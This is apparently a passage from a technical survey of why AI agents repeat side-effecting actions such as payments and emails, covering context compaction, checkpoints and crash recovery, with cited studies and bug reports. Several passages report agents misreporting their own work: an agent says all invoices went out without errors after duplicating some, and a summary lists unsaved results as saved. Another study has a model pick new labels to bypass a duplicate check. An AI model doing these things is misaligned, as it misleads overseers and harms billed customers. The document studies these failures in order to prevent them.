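It is less certain why the model repeated itself. Retell's staff blame an earlier request for a whole month of free slots, which filled the model's context with an unusually long reply. The customer points to a timeout logged just before the bookings. The software could have reacted to the timeout by querying the model again, with each response producing one call, but the staff found all five calls in a single response. The staff's explanation is plausible, though one incident isn't enough to confirm it.

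Other reports are weaker. marcelo7's post, *Multimodal Live API (v1beta) triggers identical tool calls twice in rapid succession*, describes a voice assistant built on Google's Gemini that received the same call twice within milliseconds or seconds. The person who replied on Google's forum couldn't reproduce the problem. The model may have made only one call, which the connection then delivered twice. Call IDs help distinguish repeated calls from repeated deliveries, because a call that arrives twice should keep its ID, while Retell's five calls had different ones.

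*(v5) Double answers / Multiple tool-calls issue* describes repeated calls to one tool within a single answer, and *Responses API Bugs* reports unnecessary extra calls to a tool that only looks up the date. In *FunctionCallingMode.ANY yielded 24 parallel tool calls*, a developer complains of 24 calls at once, which would be duplicates only if they matched each other. Oracle's documentation for its agent software says it is "more common than you think" for a model to book a flight twice in one run, but this is a vendor's remark, not a measurement.

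Repeats over several turns can have a different cause. Shahin reports a real case in which an agent created seven empty documents with the same title, although every call had succeeded. The user had asked for a catalogue summary to share and email, but the agent had no tool for reading the catalogue, writing in a document, sharing it or sending an email. It kept using its one relevant tool, which created documents. Kimi's documentation advises developers who see repeated calls to check first that each call has a matching result in the conversation. If a result is missing, the model could have no record that the action was completed.

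Byte-for-byte repeats are easy to detect, and Retell says it plans to merge identical calls within one turn. A workaround from marcelo7 ignores an identical call that arrives within about three seconds, but it may also drop a deliberate repeat.

Another option is to allow only one call per response. In an example from LangChain, which makes software for building agents, a model told to call an addition tool twice called it only once under this setting. An agent running in a loop could still make the second call on its next turn, after receiving the first result. That takes longer, but it gives the agent a chance to detect that the appointment already exists.

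### When the service checks the key too late

The clinic's booking system checked for an existing appointment before creating a new one. All five requests passed this check before any had saved an appointment. The check did catch later requests that arrived one at a time.

The same gap can cause duplicates even with a correct idempotency key, as in the simulated service from the previous section that doesn't reserve a key while the first request is pending. Retinraj checked every sequence of up to four calls, 25,209 across the tasks and starting conditions. Retries with the original key never produced a duplicate when the service reserved the key on arrival, but they did in 4,110 sequences when it didn't. These counts of possible sequences don't show how often the fault would occur in practice.

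Retinraj also replayed the six cases in which GPT-6 Luna had tried to repeat a request despite having information that it was pending. With the weaker service and no other protection, all six produced a duplicate, even though each retry carried the original key. Li's result of no duplicates in 432 repeats therefore applies only to services that enforce the key while the first request is still pending.

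AWS recommends closing the gap with a conditional write, which creates a record only if none exists under that key. Only one of two simultaneous retries can then succeed. Retell's staff suggested a similar rule for the clinic's database, that no two appointments can have the same patient, time and treatment room. That rule needs no key from the model, and it can't block a booking that somebody wanted, because a patient never needs the same slot twice. A coffee customer may want the same order twice, so the shop still needs a key to tell a retry from an order for a second box.

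## Losing the record of a completed action when the context is shortened

An agent can repeat an action because it has lost the record of doing it. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness sends it the history each time. If the harness shortens that history by removing the tool call that emailed invoice 15 and its acknowledgement, the model has no record that the invoice was sent and may email it again.

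Harnesses shorten the history because it would otherwise outgrow the context window. *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) puts the usual trigger at 70–90% of the window. SyFI TraceLab's *How many context compactions does a coding session undergo?* counted large, lasting drops in context size as compactions and found at least one in 8.8% of 8,058 coding sessions. The share was 17.4% for OpenAI's Codex and 4.4% for Claude. Sessions with any compaction averaged 3.5, and 79% of compactions happened while the agent was working rather than after a new user message. An agent that runs for weeks, like Mona, probably goes through many more.

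### Four ways to shorten a history

| Method | What the model still sees | What it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping old messages | The latest calls and results, word for word | Everything earlier, including actions the task needed only once |
| Clearing old tool results | The old calls without their replies | The acknowledgements |
| Summarising | A short account, often with the last few messages | Exact lists, identifiers and the reasons for decisions |
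| Handing over to another agent | A summary of someone else's work | The same details, and any sign that the work is its own |

The simplest way to shorten the context is to drop messages, and users may not notice. Dust, which makes software that runs agents for businesses, used to remove old messages automatically and says that this was "invisible to users". It now offers summaries instead and warns that they can omit details.

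Clearing is more selective. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a version that removes the model's old reasoning first, then old tool results, and optionally the tool calls too. If the call to send invoice 15 remains but its result is removed, the agent sees an attempt with no outcome, much as it would after a timeout. If the call is removed as well, the agent sees no sign of the attempt.

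An agent can also repeat itself when it loses only its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that affected its coding agent from 26 March to 10 April 2026. After a session had been idle for an hour, the software was supposed to clear old reasoning once, but it cleared it on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Anthropic doesn't mention any duplicate purchases or messages.

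In a handover, the new agent depends on the old one's notes. *RECAP* (2026), a study of training agents to work with compaction, includes a prompt stating that another agent has already started on the problem and instructing the model to "avoid duplicating work". The model can follow that instruction only if the summary shows which work is finished.

The losses can also build up. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each compaction starts from the output of the last one and can only discard more. If each compaction has a 99% chance of keeping the record of a particular payment, the record has a 96% chance of surviving four compactions and a 69% chance of surviving 37, the 99th percentile among Codex sessions with at least one compaction.

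### Thirty invoices and three customers billed twice

Suppose an agent has to email 30 invoices, each to a different customer. After sending the fourteenth, it writes a progress note. It sends three more, and then the harness summarises the history and copies the number 14 from the note.

| What happens | Emails sent so far | What the agent's context shows |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends invoices 1–14 and notes its progress | 14 | Invoices 1–14 sent |
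| It sends invoices 15–17, and the email service acknowledges each one | 17 | Invoices 1–17 sent |
| The harness replaces the history with a summary | 17 | "Invoices 1–14 sent. Next: 15" |
| The agent sends invoices 15–30 | 33 | Invoices 1–30 sent |

The task required 30 invoice emails, but the service sent 33 because customers 15, 16 and 17 were each sent two. The agent reports that it sent all 30 invoices without errors, which agrees with everything in its context.

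In this failure, the first call succeeds and the agent receives the service's confirmation, but the harness later removes that confirmation from the context. No call has failed, so nothing prompts the agent to be careful. This differs from misreading an error, where the agent never had a reliable answer about whether the action took effect. All twelve of Li's fault modes occur at the service and none shortens the context, so the strong models' good results after a lost acknowledgement don't show how they would handle a confirmation that was received and then removed.

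Checking the Sent folder would work well if the agent did it, since most of the 17 emails have been there for some time, though the last one might not appear yet. An idempotency key based on the invoice number would probably stop the duplicates too, but a random key generated by the model would not, because it was lost with the rest of the history.

Even a summary with the right total can cause duplicates. Suppose an agent has to email 30 invoices. It sends 1–10 and 14–20, 17 in total, and skips 11–13 because it is waiting for addresses. If the summary records only "17 sent", the agent may continue from 18 and send the last thirteen. The Sent folder then contains the required 30 emails, but three customers have received the same invoice twice and three have received none. A summary therefore needs to identify the finished items, not just count them.

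### The Koog agent that started again

JetBrains' *When Tool-Calling Becomes an Addiction* describes how, in 2025, an engineer investigated an agent that restarted its entire task after its history was compressed. He traced the fault in Koog, JetBrains' open-source framework for building agents. The agent was fixing a bug in how a mathematics library read fractions, and after about 100 messages it was close to its context limit. Koog prompted the model with a series of questions, such as what it had achieved so far, and replaced the history with the answers.

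The answers were useless because the model had responded with more tool calls. The engineer removed all the tools, but the model called one anyway. Moving the request for a summary into the system prompt didn't help either. He concluded that a hundred rounds of calls and results had set a pattern that the model kept following. In one attempt, the model wrote a summary, but put it inside a file it was trying to save.

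He fixed this by pasting the whole history into one message, marked as material to summarise. This broke the pattern, and the model produced proper summaries straight away.

The agent still started from the beginning, although it now worked faster. It had a list of facts about the project but no explanation of where they came from. The engineer added a message in the agent's voice to explain that it had been working on the task, had needed to compress its memory and had got this far. After a short user message telling it to continue, the agent picked up where it had left off.

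The first explanation is convincing because a change in format alone fixed the summaries. The second fix is harder to explain because it changed who seemed to be speaking, what the agent knew about the interruption, and the instruction to continue, all at the same time. JetBrains reports one task and doesn't count the repeated actions. The restart did little damage because reading the same source files again changes nothing, but an agent that restarted the invoice task after 17 emails would send 17 duplicates.

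### Counting repeats after compaction

Agents repeated themselves before compaction was common. *DeLoop* (2026) cites a finding from AgentBench, a 2024 test suite, that agents ran out of steps mostly because they kept repeating earlier content. To show that compaction causes repeats, researchers therefore need to compare the number of repeats after compaction with the number from the same agent at the same point without it.

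Min, Wu and colleagues made that comparison in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), using AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that an agent operates through tool calls. At each compaction, they saved the state of the apps and let the agent continue from it several times, sometimes with the context from just before the compaction and sometimes with the new summary. The study covered 590 compactions and 4,640 continuations of up to five actions each.

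At the first action, the summary led to about 11 more failed actions and about 3 more exact repeats per 100 than the original context did. The increase in repeats was larger at the second action and remained above zero through the fifth.

The repeats include any call identical to an earlier one, and many were probably lookups, which are a sensible way to recover a lost fact. A reworded second email wouldn't count as a repeat. The result is good evidence that compaction makes agents repeat earlier work, but it doesn't measure how often an action takes effect twice.

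A second test by Min and colleagues may be more relevant to payments and messages. They sampled an agent's next action at the point where it was about to end its task. With a very tight limit of about 2,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), the agent chose to finish in 45% of samples when it had a summary and 67% when it had the full history. An agent that doesn't detect that it has finished may look for more to do, most obviously the task it has just completed.

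Dropping the oldest messages did better in this test, at 77%. An agent can often tell from its most recent steps how far it has got. In the invoice example, an agent that could see only its last three calls would know to continue with invoice 18. But if it had also emailed the finance department at the start, it would have lost the record of that email.

Dropping older messages also causes problems when the agent still needs them. *ContextWeaver* (2026) describes a coding agent that could see only its last six tool results. In one run, 33 of its 110 steps repeated an earlier read command word for word, and in another, 32 of 88 did. Both runs reached their spending limit before the agent had edited any files. These runs were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is.

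Agents can also repeat work when the record of it survives. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that analyse data, most models kept 92–100% of the values they had calculated each time the harness rewrote their memory, but some still repeated their work. Among models that tended to answer too early, 81% of the repeats checked a value that was still in memory. GPT-5.5 made 100 or more calls in 42% of its runs in one set-up with compaction, and in none of its runs without it.

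*DeLoop* found that in about 70% of tasks, Qwen3-8B, a small model, proposed a call it had already executed. Training the model on its own repeats reduced this to 13.6%. However, the study counts a repeat as a loop only if it returns the same result. Sending a second email normally returns a new message number, so this definition would exclude many of the repeats that matter most.

### What users have reported

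Bug reports describe the same behaviour in everyday use. 0xbyt4 (2026) reports that the Hermes agent kept rereading the same files after compaction without writing anything, because the summary had dropped the list of files it had read. SHINTARO, in *Automatic compaction does not trigger task-state recovery*, says that Codex may repeat work after compaction but recovers if the user tells it to review the files and history first. This suggests the agent could have found out what it had done by checking them, but didn't.

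fubar-coder, in */compact causes the agent to continue unexpectedly*, describes a coding agent that had answered a question and should have waited for the user. After an automatic compaction, it went back to earlier or unrelated tasks. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that agents with a summary are worse at stopping.

None of the three reports involves a repeated payment or message. *Compaction Traps* (2026), a blog post, lists duplicate notifications as a consequence but gives no example. The evidence so far is that compaction causes repeated work, some of which could have side effects. Most of the reports involve coding agents, and most of what these agents repeat is harmless, so the lack of a billing case may partly reflect who files bug reports.

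### When the summary claims too much

A summary can also list work as finished when it isn't. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents a case in Claude Code from 11 July 2026. The agent ran a script to send a series of queries to an online service and save the answers in a file. The first two queries succeeded and their results appeared on the screen, but the system killed the script before it saved them.

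The summary listed both queries as completed, with their results, but omitted that the script had been killed. A new session with a different Claude model accepted this, as did a separate Claude chat and the user. When the user finally opened the file, it contained eleven failed queries and no successful results. The failed queries presumably came from another run, since the script was killed before it saved anything.

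This error leaves work undone. If the summary in the invoice example had recorded 20 invoices when the agent had sent 17, three customers would not have received a bill. *CarryOn* (2026), a study of what agents should keep in context, addresses one cause of this error with a prompt rule against marking an action as done before executing it.

In the main incident in *Compaction as Epistemic Failure*, two queries had worked and returned real results, but the summary wrongly listed them as saved. The paper calls these results fabricated, which is too strong. The evidence is also thin, with one main incident and one user. Three other failures in the paper, including a database that hadn't synchronised for twenty days, show an agent relying on its context but don't seem to involve a faulty summary.

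The paper recommends marking the output of any killed command as unconfirmed and checking it against the saved file. That is right for a script whose purpose is to produce a file. But if the script were paying suppliers and the system killed it after two payments, the file would be empty even though both suppliers had been paid. An agent that trusted the file would pay them again. To avoid this, the agent would have to check the payment service's records, because the payments took effect there.

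### Larger windows and better summaries

A larger context window postpones the problem. If the whole invoice task fits, the harness never has to summarise it. But *Building an internal agent*, a developer's notes on an agent for company use, reports running out of space even with a window of more than a million tokens. *Slipstream* (2026) explains that harnesses also often compact well before the window is full, because models tend to use very long contexts less well.

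Experiments have given mixed results on whether an agent should keep its full history. In *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026), an agent that filled in expense forms did better with only its last five tool calls than with its full history. Old calls showed outdated versions of the form, which could mislead the agent. The current form also showed how much of the expense remained to be entered, so the agent could see its progress. An email tool doesn't usually show who is still waiting for an invoice, so an agent sending invoices usually can't see its progress this way.

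Min and colleagues found the opposite for one model in AppWorld, and their study is also one of the few to measure the effect of a better summary. At each of 12 compactions, they wrote three summaries and let the agent continue from each. From each set of three, they picked the summaries that led to the fewest and the most failed or repeated actions, then had a model use these pairs to improve the instructions for writing summaries. The table shows the share of 168 new tasks that agents completed, averaged over two runs. The compressed versions had a limit of 4,096 tokens.

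| What the agent could see | MiniMax-M3 | Kimi-K2.7-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85.7% | 82.7% |
| Recent messages only | 63.7% | 58.3% |
| Summary with standard instructions | 71.4% | 46.1% |
| Summary with improved instructions | 77.1% | 84.5% |

The improved instructions helped both models, although the team developed them using only MiniMax-M3. The gain for Kimi-K2.7-Code was very large, but its small lead over the full history could easily be due to chance. The final test measured completed tasks, so it isn't certain that the agents repeated fewer actions. It also used a far smaller context than most working agents have.

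A harness can check a summary before discarding the history it replaces. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of coding agents, found only one that does so, Google's Gemini CLI. After the summary is written, Gemini CLI prompts the model to check whether anything critical is missing. For the invoice task, a harness could prompt more specifically for the numbers of the invoices already sent, then compare the list with the calls in the old history and correct it.

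### Waiting before compacting

*Why I'm gating compaction on the last tool call*, by an engineer at the software-testing company mabl, describes an agent whose click on a web page failed. The harness compacted the history before the agent could respond, and the agent switched to a completely different approach. The engineer plans to block compaction right after a failed call unless the context window is full, and otherwise to wait for a couple of successful calls.

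mabl gives no measurements. The rule could help after a timeout, when a careless summary might shorten "no reply, outcome unknown" to "sending failed" and so invite a second attempt. It would have done nothing for the 30 invoices. The three calls before that compaction had all succeeded, so the harness would have considered it a good moment to compact.

### Keeping the record somewhere else

To prevent the agent from losing track of finished actions, the harness can keep a list of them and show it to the model after every compaction. 0xbyt4 proposed this for Hermes, with a list of the files the agent had read and a warning when it read one again. A prompt published in *FOCUS* (2026) uses a related design, which shows the agent its own notes alongside the harness's record of its progress. For 30 invoices, the list would take a few hundred tokens. The harness would write it from the acknowledgements,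 so it wouldn't depend on what a summariser kept.

A list of completed actions can't stop a model from repeating one, and some models repeat actions that are still on record. A stricter design checks each call against the record before running it. *DeLoop* tested a blocker that refuses repeated calls and returns the earlier result. The small model still proposed a repeat in 71% of tasks, about as often as without the blocker, but the blocker refused these calls. A harness would block a duplicate invoice in the same way if it could recognise a reworded email as the same action.

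*Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026) applies the idea to coding agents. Its software, Ledger, records what the agent has read and changed and stops redundant commands before they run. *Compaction Traps* recommends a similar lookup before any call that would be harmful to repeat. The lookup also works for long tasks, because the harness can check one invoice at a time, whereas a list of 10,000 invoices would fill much of a context window.

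*Building an internal agent* describes a simpler method, saving the old context as a file that the agent can search. The developer says this works well but doesn't report a test. Like SHINTARO's advice to review the files before continuing, it helps only if the agent looks for missing information, and a summary that lists 14 finished invoices gives it no particular reason to look.

Some designs deliberately remove the records that would prevent duplicates. Semenov and Dorofeev built a system that discards old material instead of having a model summarise it. It removes completed actions before research, because the results of an action still exist outside the context. One agent completed 89 tasks in a single session this way, with no measurable loss of accuracy. The method works for coding, because an agent that opens a file sees its earlier edit. It is riskier for email, because an agent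 won't see that a message has gone out unless it opens the Sent folder. A developer using this method for a billing agent should exempt records of sent messages and payments from removal, or keep a separate copy of them.

A record kept outside the context helps only if it is accurate. If the harness records an invoice as sent before sending it and the send fails, the customer gets no invoice. If the harness sends the invoice first but crashes before updating the record, the agent may send it again after the restart.

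## Issuing a call again after a crash, resume or restart

A harness can't charge a customer and record the charge in a single step. A bank can move money between two of its own accounts in one database transaction, which either completes or changes nothing, but no such transaction covers both a payment company's database and the harness's saved progress. One of them has to change first, and a crash can happen before the other changes.

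Long agent runs rely on checkpoints, which are saved states that let an interrupted run resume. If the process stops after the payment but before it saves the next checkpoint, the resumed run starts from a state saved before the customer paid. The table follows the $120 charge from the first section when the process saves the checkpoint after the payment and when it saves it before, at a service that doesn't recognise repeated requests.

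| Step | Acting first | Recording first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The service charges $120 | The harness records the invoice as paid |
| 2 | The process crashes before recording the charge | The process crashes before requesting the charge |
| 3 | The resumed run finds no charge on record | The resumed run finds a charge on record |
| 4 | It charges the customer again and sends a receipt | It skips the charge and sends a receipt |
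| Result | The customer pays $240 (a duplicate) | The customer pays nothing (an omission) |

He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, call the mistake in the right-hand column "premature belief activation". Their example is an agent that records "order placed" before the database has confirmed the order. A developer can choose the less harmful error for each action. It's probably better to send an appointment reminder twice than not at all, while a large transfer can usually wait until someone notices that it's missing.

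In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 96 small workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed online resources. They ran each workflow with the action before the checkpoint and with the checkpoint before the action. Each time, they caused a failure between the two steps, then resumed the workflow with the framework's own recovery. An action was repeated or skipped in 90 workflows when the action came first, and in 93 when the checkpoint came first.

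The rates are this high because every test put a failure in the gap. How often a real crash lands there depends largely on how long the gap lasts. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments a day, one after another, and its process crashes once a day at a random moment. If the harness records each payment within 50 milliseconds, the gaps add up to 500 seconds a day, and a crash falls into one about every six months. If the harness instead spends five seconds fetching a receipt before it saves anything, a crash falls into a gap about four days a week.

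### Recording the intention

A harness can make two records, one before it acts and one after. If it finds "about to charge $120" after a crash but no matching "charged", it has a reason to check. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, distinguishes three situations after a crash:

- The harness saved no intention. It can't have sent the request, so it can start afresh.
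- The harness saved an intention and can establish that it hadn't begun to send the request. It can safely abandon the old attempt.
- The harness may have begun to send the request. The outcome is unknown until evidence from the service settles it.

In the third situation, the harness can't tell whether the call took effect, just as an agent can't after a timeout, and the same remedies apply. It has to save any idempotency key along with the intention, because a key held only in memory is lost in the crash. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) sets out rules of this kind. If the crash came before the request went out, the harness sends the request with the saved key. If the crash came after the service acted but before the receipt, the harness uses the same key to check the outcome with the service.

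### No duplicates, but no answer either

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, a preprint from November 2026, tested such records by crashing the software on purpose. The main experiment ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux, with ten kinds of fault. Three were crashes, which happened after the software had reserved an action, just before the action took effect, or between the effect and the final record. The others were a lost or delayed reply, a repeated delivery, a pause or forced stop, a failure to save evidence, a failure to save the final record, an invalid permission, and tampering with the evidence. An earlier section described the paper's follow-up with lost and delayed replies.

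The study compared four set-ups. The simplest ran every action, even without valid permission. The second rejected invalid permissions, and the third also kept durable permissions and an ordinary log. None of these three kept a record that could stop a repeat. The full set-up reserved each action in a ledger before sending it, gave it a fixed identifier that the target service checked, and queried the service after a crash. Three further versions of the full set-up removed the ledger, the query or the protection against tampering.

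| Set-up | Trials with a repeated effect | Outcome unclear after a crash that followed the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three simpler set-ups | 117 of 200 | 34 of 100 |
| Full set-up without the query | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 |
| Full set-up | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 |

The first column of results combines crashes after the effect with repeated deliveries. The second column shows why suppressing duplicates wasn't enough. After a crash, the ledger listed the action as in progress, so the software did not run it again and reported its outcome as ambiguous. That prevented a duplicate, but the ledger entry would have been the same if the crash had come just before the action took effect. The query resolved the ambiguity because the target service had its own record.

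In all 100 crashes in the last column, the action had taken effect but the simpler set-ups had no final record of it, so their apparent advantage over the middle row may be misleading. Removing the ledger caused a similar problem. In all 170 trials that tested for it, the action had taken effect but the software had no final record. There were still no duplicates in 300 trials, because the target service recognised repeats.

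Some of the 117 repeats wouldn't count as duplicate effects under the definition in the first section. The actions were adding an alert, updating a support ticket and moving a case from one state to another. A second ticket update with the same values may change nothing, but the study still counts it. In the follow-up, the simpler set-ups repeated every alert and ticket update but none of the case changes, because the service moved a case only if it was still in the expected state and so rejected the second request. A developer who can make an action depend on the current state in this way gets some protection without a key.

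Recovery was fast, with a median of 0.28 seconds on Linux and 1.09 seconds on Windows. But the full set-up didn't mark an action as complete without saved evidence, so a failure to save the evidence left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. A company would have to decide whether it prefers leaving actions unresolved to completing payments without proof.

The study has one author and no peer review, and its data aren't public. Its thousands of trials reuse 96 model responses from 24 cases, so they provide much less information than thousands of separate tasks would. It also replayed those saved responses after each fault, so no model could make a different decision after a crash. That possibility is the main difference between an agent and other software here.

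A stored reply can also be out of date. Zhu and colleagues point out that a service's answer to a repeated request may describe the result of the first request without proving that the goal is still met. If a coworker refunded the $120 while the agent was down, the stored reply would still show a successful charge.

### Four kinds of restart

An interrupted action can go out again in four ways, which differ in how much the new attempt knows about the old one.

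| What happens | Where the new attempt starts | What it may repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A framework reruns a step from its beginning | The last checkpoint | Everything the step had already done |
| A queue delivers a message again | The message | Everything done in response to it |
| A scheduler starts a second run | The original instructions | The whole task |
| A model plans again from an old state | An earlier point in the conversation | The same purpose, possibly through a different call |

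They can also combine. For example, a queue might redeliver a message to an agent that then resumes from an old checkpoint and plans its next call from scratch.

### Steps that start over

LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents, divides a task into steps called nodes. A node can pause to ask a person for approval. According to LangChain's guide *Interrupts*, the node restarts from its beginning when the answer arrives, so any code before the pause runs again. In October 2026, the guide covered features of version 1.2.12.

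Suppose a node emails a customer an invoice and then asks a manager whether to charge the card. When the manager approves the next morning, the node restarts and the customer gets the invoice a second time, even though nothing has crashed and nobody has seen an error. The developer can prevent this by putting the email in a separate node or by asking for approval before sending it.

A developer on LangChain's forum complains in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume* that splitting nodes this way feels like "ceremony forced by the runtime". The developer's team found an internal setting that shows whether a node is resuming, but it seemed unsuitable for production because it also changes during automatic retries.

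LangChain's *Durable execution* recommends wrapping each operation that has a side effect in its own "task", so that LangGraph can reuse the saved result. This reduces the risk of repeating a side effect but doesn't eliminate it. If a task starts but doesn't complete, LangGraph runs it again, so the guide advises developers to use idempotency keys or check for existing results.

The guide also describes three settings for when LangGraph saves its progress. The choice affects the invoice agent from the previous section. Suppose it emails each of the 30 invoices in a separate step, and the process crashes just after sending the seventeenth, before that step ends.

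| Setting | When LangGraph saves | Emails a new attempt could repeat |
|---|---|---|
| "exit" | When the run ends, fails with an error or pauses for a person | 17 |
| "async" | While the next step is running | 1, or slightly more if a save didn't finish |
| "sync" | Before the next step starts | 1 |

Since version 1.2, LangGraph can also shut down gracefully by finishing the current step and saving a checkpoint. That helps when a company restarts its servers to install an update, but not when the power fails.

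Some crashes happen at predictable points. Wu and colleagues built a LangGraph node that submitted a payment and then fetched the receipt. The payment went through, but the receipt service returned an error, so the node never completed and LangGraph saved no record of the payment. After the restart, the node paid again using the same approval. In such a design, every failure of the receipt service comes after the payment but before any record of it is saved.

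### Queues, schedulers and bug reports

A message queue usually keeps a message until the worker that received it confirms the job is finished. If an agent sends all 30 invoices and crashes before confirming, the queue treats the job as failed and gives the message to another worker, which sends all 30 again. The developer can store the message's identifier and look it up before starting, but a crash between storing the identifier and sending the invoices can still leave only one of the two done.

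LangGraph uses a thread ID to find a saved checkpoint, and LangChain notes that a new ID starts with an empty state. If a nightly billing job creates a random ID each time it starts, a retry after a crash can't find the list of customers the first attempt already billed. An ID based on the billing date would let the retry find the right checkpoint.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, surveyed 12 agent frameworks in March 2026 and concluded that none guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. The reports they collected include these:

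| Software | Date | Reported problem |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, issue 6208 | September 2025 | A paused node runs again before all its questions have answers |
| CrewAI, issue 1978 | 2025 | A team of agents runs twice every time a program calls it |
| Claude Code, issue 13897 | 2025 | Tools run twice after the user approves them |
| OpenHands, issue 9595 | 2025 | Messages go out twice and the agent starts twice |
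| n8n, forum post | 2025 | Repeated notifications cause repeated card charges |
| OpenClaw, security advisory | 2026 | The agent may process a replayed chat message twice |

The survey doesn't record which of these defects the developers fixed. According to Zheng and colleagues, a LangGraph maintainer confirmed the first problem and said the framework's architecture made it hard to fix. A year later, LangChain's guide still described rerunning a node as normal behaviour.

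Restarts may not explain all the reports in the survey. For example, a team of agents that runs twice every time may have an ordinary programming error. Another report, about Vercel's software, seems to be the one described earlier, in which a model repeated calls within a single answer. Only the n8n post clearly involves money. The reports are good evidence that developers in many places have seen repeated execution, but weaker evidence that restarts have often caused harm.

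### When a model plans again

Conventional workflow software also reruns code after a crash. AWS's *Determinism during replay* describes functions that run from the beginning every time they resume. Completed steps return their saved results without running again, so the program quickly gets back to where it stopped.

Replay works only if the program makes the same choices when it runs again, a property known as determinism. TanStack's *Replay and Resume*, the documentation for a workflow library, lists code that breaks determinism, such as reading the current time, drawing a random number, or branching on a setting fetched from elsewhere. Vanlightly (2025), an engineer writing about such systems, adds that side effects must be idempotent or tolerate duplication.

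A language model easily breaks the first rule. Zheng and colleagues note that rounding differences in the hardware can change a model's text even at its most repeatable setting. Wu and colleagues restored a random checkpoint in each of 1,735 runs across five frameworks and replayed the run from there. In 67.7% of the runs, at least one operation gave a different result that could affect the outcome of the task.

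Only 2.3% of the same runs left an outside effect that the restored agent had no record of. This figure doesn't reliably indicate the risk for a billing agent, because few of the tasks called an outside service. Most involved local files, databases or a simulated household.

Zheng and colleagues show how an agent can defeat a service's protection against duplicates by choosing a new reference number when it repeats a call. Their agent had to transfer $500 to Bob through a simulated bank that used reference numbers to detect repeats. The agent made up a random reference and completed the transfer. A faulty receipt then crashed the agent, and the software restored a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent repeated the transfer with a new reference, so the bank treated it as a new payment. All ten trials with a restored checkpoint produced a duplicate, and none of the ten trials without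 one did.

They conclude that agents "inevitably" write different calls after a restore, but ten trials with one model can't show that. A random reference is also meant to differ each time. A reference based on the invoice number would probably have stayed the same, and the experiment didn't test a harness that kept the original reference.

The natural remedy is for the harness to save the model's reply before running the call it contains, as workflow software does with other results. After a crash, the harness resends the saved call with its original key, without querying the model again. If the crash comes before the harness has saved the reply, it hasn't sent the call yet, so a new call with a new key does no harm. This makes an agent about as safe to restart as a conventional program, provided that the service honours the key.

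### When the agent has to write something new

Saving the model's reply doesn't help if the reply itself was wrong. Suppose an agent writes a short program to charge three customers, and the program stops at the third because of a misspelled field name. The same program would fail there again, so the agent has to correct it. If the agent runs the corrected program from the top, it charges the first two customers twice.

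In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) looked for such cases in 13,988 recorded runs on AppWorld, the set of simulated apps described earlier. They found 1,897 programs that failed after sending at least one request to change something. After 70.6% of these failures, the agent rewrote the program and sent those requests again, so this kind of repeat doesn't require a crash or a lost reply.

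Most of these recoveries did no harm, for example because the agent emptied the shopping cart before filling it again. In a sample of 143 recoveries where the first program had demonstrably changed something, 30 were harmful. After adjusting for how they sampled, Trofimov and Novikov estimate a harm rate of 24.6%, with a 95% interval of 15.6% to 34.4%. Twenty of the 30 duplicated an effect, 4 destroyed existing data and 6 made some other wrong change, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. The agents hardly ever repaired the damage.

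Nearly all the confirmed cases came from one shopping app, and most of the models were old or small, so the rate may not apply to current agents doing other work. The failures arose naturally, though, so the study is a useful complement to experiments that inject failures.

Trofimov and Novikov also gave one small model a way to label each operation, so that a repeated label would return the stored result. In 17 test cases, the model caused harm 6 times without labels, 5 times with them, and 7 times when the software also rejected calls that bypassed the labels. Differences this small could easily be chance. The labels didn't help because the model could get around them by choosing new ones. In a version where the harness had labelled the earlier calls itself, the software reported a conflict three times when the model tried to repeat finished work, and each time the model chose a new label.

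This result looks worse than LIMBO's, where models reused the original key in 88% of repeats. But LIMBO's agents were stronger and mostly had to resend a single call, while this model was rewriting a whole program. Trofimov and Novikov also cite another study, Rubicon, in which agents made new keys in 29 of 66 crash recoveries. Both findings support having the harness manage the keys.

A harness that recognises repeats by their content would do better here, but it would also mistake some necessary writes for repeats. By Trofimov and Novikov's strictest comparison, it would have matched 96 of the 113 duplicated writes, along with 250 writes that the task required, such as putting a product back into a cart that the agent had just emptied.

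Zheng and colleagues propose using a second model to judge whether a call is a repeat. Software between the agent and its tools would keep a log of irreversible actions. After a restore, the second model would compare each new call with the log, ignoring details such as reference numbers. If the amount and recipient matched, the software would return the old result. Otherwise, it would block the call until someone explicitly approved a new course of action.

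This proposal hasn't been built yet, and the second model could also make mistakes. The log also has to be complete. If the software logs a transfer only after the bank replies, a crash just before the reply leaves no record of the transfer to compare. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recovery systems for agents and finds that all of them still require reconciling local records with the outside service's.

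## How these causes compare with retry bugs in conventional software

Conventional software also charges customers twice. If agents do so for the same reasons, a company can protect itself with existing remedies, but some of those remedies may fail if the reasons are different.

### What goes wrong when ordinary programs retry

*If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?* (Stoica, Sethi and colleagues, 2024) examines 70 retry bugs in open-source programs that store, search and process large amounts of data.

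| What the retry code got wrong | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to retry | 25 | Hive treated a cancelled task as a failed one and put it back in the queue |
| When to retry, and how often | 23 | HDFS retried without end if an administrator set the limit to a negative number |
| How to retry | 22 | Spark started a second copy of a slow job stage, and the two copies corrupted a shared progress record |

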